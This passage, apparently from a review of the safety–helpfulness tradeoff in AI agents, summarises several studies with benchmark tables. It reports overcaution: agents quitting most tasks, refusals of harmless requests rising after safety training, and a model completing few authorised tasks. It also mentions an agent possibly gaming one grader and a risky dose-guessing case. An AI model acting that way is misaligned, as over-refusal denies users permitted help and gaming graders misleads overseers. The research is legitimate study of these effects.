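His main finding is that about 84% of the safety gain survived later training on helpfulness, whereas safety training erased nearly all the effect of earlier helpfulness training. He had expected the helpfulness stage to undo much of the safety training. But he can't rule out that the helpfulness training didn't work well. The table gives some reason to suspect this, because that training on its own left average helpfulness unchanged, even though GPT-5.1's score shows there was room to improve.

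He also cautions that he tested one training method on one benchmark, that none of the four models was near the state of the art, and that he cannot explain the mechanism.

Changing the agents' instructions reduced helpfulness much less on the same benchmark. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told agents to quit whenever they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. Across 12 models, safety rose by an average of 0.40 points and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness. The researchers suggest that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway.

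The absolute scores in the two studies aren't comparable. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.78 for helpfulness in the quitting study and 2.25 in Plaut's, even though versions of the same model rated both. Its safety score was also much lower in the quitting study (0.45 versus 1.39), so a difference in the helpfulness rubric can't be the only cause.

### A search agent that became safer without losing accuracy

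In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2026) report almost no loss of utility from safety training in agents that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 79,168 factual questions mixed with 12,204 harmful requests. On a factual question, the agent received a reward for the right answer. On a harmful request, it received a larger reward for a safe response that offered useful alternatives than for a bare refusal, and a penalty for an unsafe response. Each search query also earned a smaller reward if it was safe or a smaller penalty if it was unsafe.

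Utility is the share of answers that exactly match the reference answer on three sets of factual questions. The safety measure uses three sets of harmful requests instead, and a language model marks each response as safe or unsafe. The table compares the method's percentages with those from training on factual questions alone.

| Measure | 3B, factual questions only | 3B, SafeSearch | 7B, factual questions only | 7B, SafeSearch |
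|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, RRB | 51.4 | 14.3 | 32.4 | 6.7 |
| Harmful responses, StrongREJECT | 63.5 | 15.0 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| Harmful responses, WildTeaming | 88.6 | 48.9 | 87.3 | 15.6 |
| Correct answers, TriviaQA | 49.5 | 49.0 | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| Correct answers, HotpotQA | 34.7 | 33.4 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| Correct answers, Bamboogle | 28.5 | 29.9 | 38.7 | 40.8 |

Harmful responses fell by more than 70% in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the smaller model on WildTeaming, a set of disguised harmful requests, where the rate fell by only 45%. The paper nonetheless claims a reduction of more than 70% on all three sets. Accuracy changed only slightly, rising in some cases and falling in others.

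Exact match on factual questions does not measure how often an agent refuses harmless requests. On 300 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the 7-billion-parameter agent's refusal rate rose from 1.0% to 12.1%. A version trained without the reward for helpful alternatives refused 27.3%, yet its average accuracy on the factual questions was within half a point of the agent trained on those questions alone. Some of these refusals are debatable because the agent declined part of a request but offered a reasonable alternative.

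Zhan and colleagues also had a language model grade the helpfulness of safe responses from 1 to 4, using OpenAI's scale. Whether training raised or lowered the scores depended on the judge. On the RRB requests, training raised the 7-billion-parameter agent's average from 2.55 to 2.76 when the judge was the model that had supplied the training rewards, but lowered it from 2.38 to 2.27 when the judge was Claude Sonnet 4. The agent may have learned to score well with one particular judge, though each average also depends on which responses that judge classifies as safe. Harmful responses fell substantially under both judges.

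### Why the two training results are compatible

Zhan and colleagues measure utility on questions that have no harmful answer, where the covariance formula predicts no tax. The many factual questions in the training mix probably helped prevent the indirect losses that safety training causes in other models. Plaut measures safety and helpfulness on the same tasks. In many of them, an agent can appear to finish most quickly by taking a risk.

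The difference also depends on whether the agent has to take the risk to succeed. Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space. It can delete large files without checking what they are, check first and delete only temporary files, or refuse. The first two succeed, and only the first is risky. Now suppose the user asks for a larger dose of a drug, and the agent can't find the right amount in the records or with its tools. It can guess, ask or refuse. If the checker tests only whether the record shows a higher dose, only guessing passes.

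Let each successful action have a reward of 1 and each risky action a penalty of 1, with β = 1 and equal starting probabilities for all actions. Raising the safety multiplier λ from 0 to 2 lowers success on the disk task from 84% to 76%, because some probability moves to refusing. On the dose task, success falls from 58% to 16%. If λ keeps rising, success levels off at 73% on the disk task and approaches zero on the dose task.

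If helpfulness is defined without regard to harm, the search agents must also have become less helpful on harmful requests. Someone who asks for a phishing email and gets advice on spotting one has not received what they asked for, and exact match on factual questions can't measure that loss.

### Where task success is a poor measure of usefulness

A pass-or-fail measure gives no credit for partial help. After safety training, the agent in the metformin example asked for the new dose and scored 2 for helpfulness, which Plaut thinks may be slightly generous. A pass-or-fail measure would score that question the same as a refusal. In ToolEmu, the question also ends the episode, so an agent that asks cannot finish the task. The simulated user in *CRM-Agent-Bench* can reply, so some of the measured tax might disappear there. *ST-WebAgentBench* also reports partial completion, but an agent that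 passes one of five checks gets the same credit as one that passes four.

Side effects affect the score only if someone thought to check for them. The double purchase counted as a failure because the task included a check on the final records. It would have counted as a success if the task had included checks on only the reply and the actions.

Some tasks shouldn't be completed, and the usual remedy of counting a refusal as a success makes the utility measure partly a measure of safety. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) uses four versions of each task: an ordinary one, an authorised one that looks risky, an unauthorised one that looks routine, and an openly harmful one. Language models judge the actions and the end state, and a safe refusal can count as correct handling on the last two versions. GPT-5.5 was safe on 99.5% of the unauthorised tasks that looked routine, but it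 completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky. Its utility over all four versions was 65.9%.

The same results include a standard Qwen3.8-27B and an "uncensored" variant. The table gives each model's score in percent. The difference between the scores is counted as the tax, which assumes that the models differ mainly in safety training.

| Utility measure | Uncensored | Standard | Tax |
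|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised tasks that look risky | 90.2 | 37.1 | 53.1 |
| All four versions | 51.4 | 71.9 | −20.5 |

Half of the tasks in the second row are harmful, so the standard model gains utility by refusing them. The human check on the judges is fairly loose. On a four-point scale, their helpfulness ratings were within one point of a person's in 91% of comparisons. But errors of that size are unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

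*SwarmSafe-Delta* gives each task a harmless and a risky setting that differ in one fact, such as whether someone has approved the action. The agent chooses one script, and the researchers run it in both settings. They count success in the harmless setting separately from violations in the risky one, so refusing a forbidden action can't raise the utility score.
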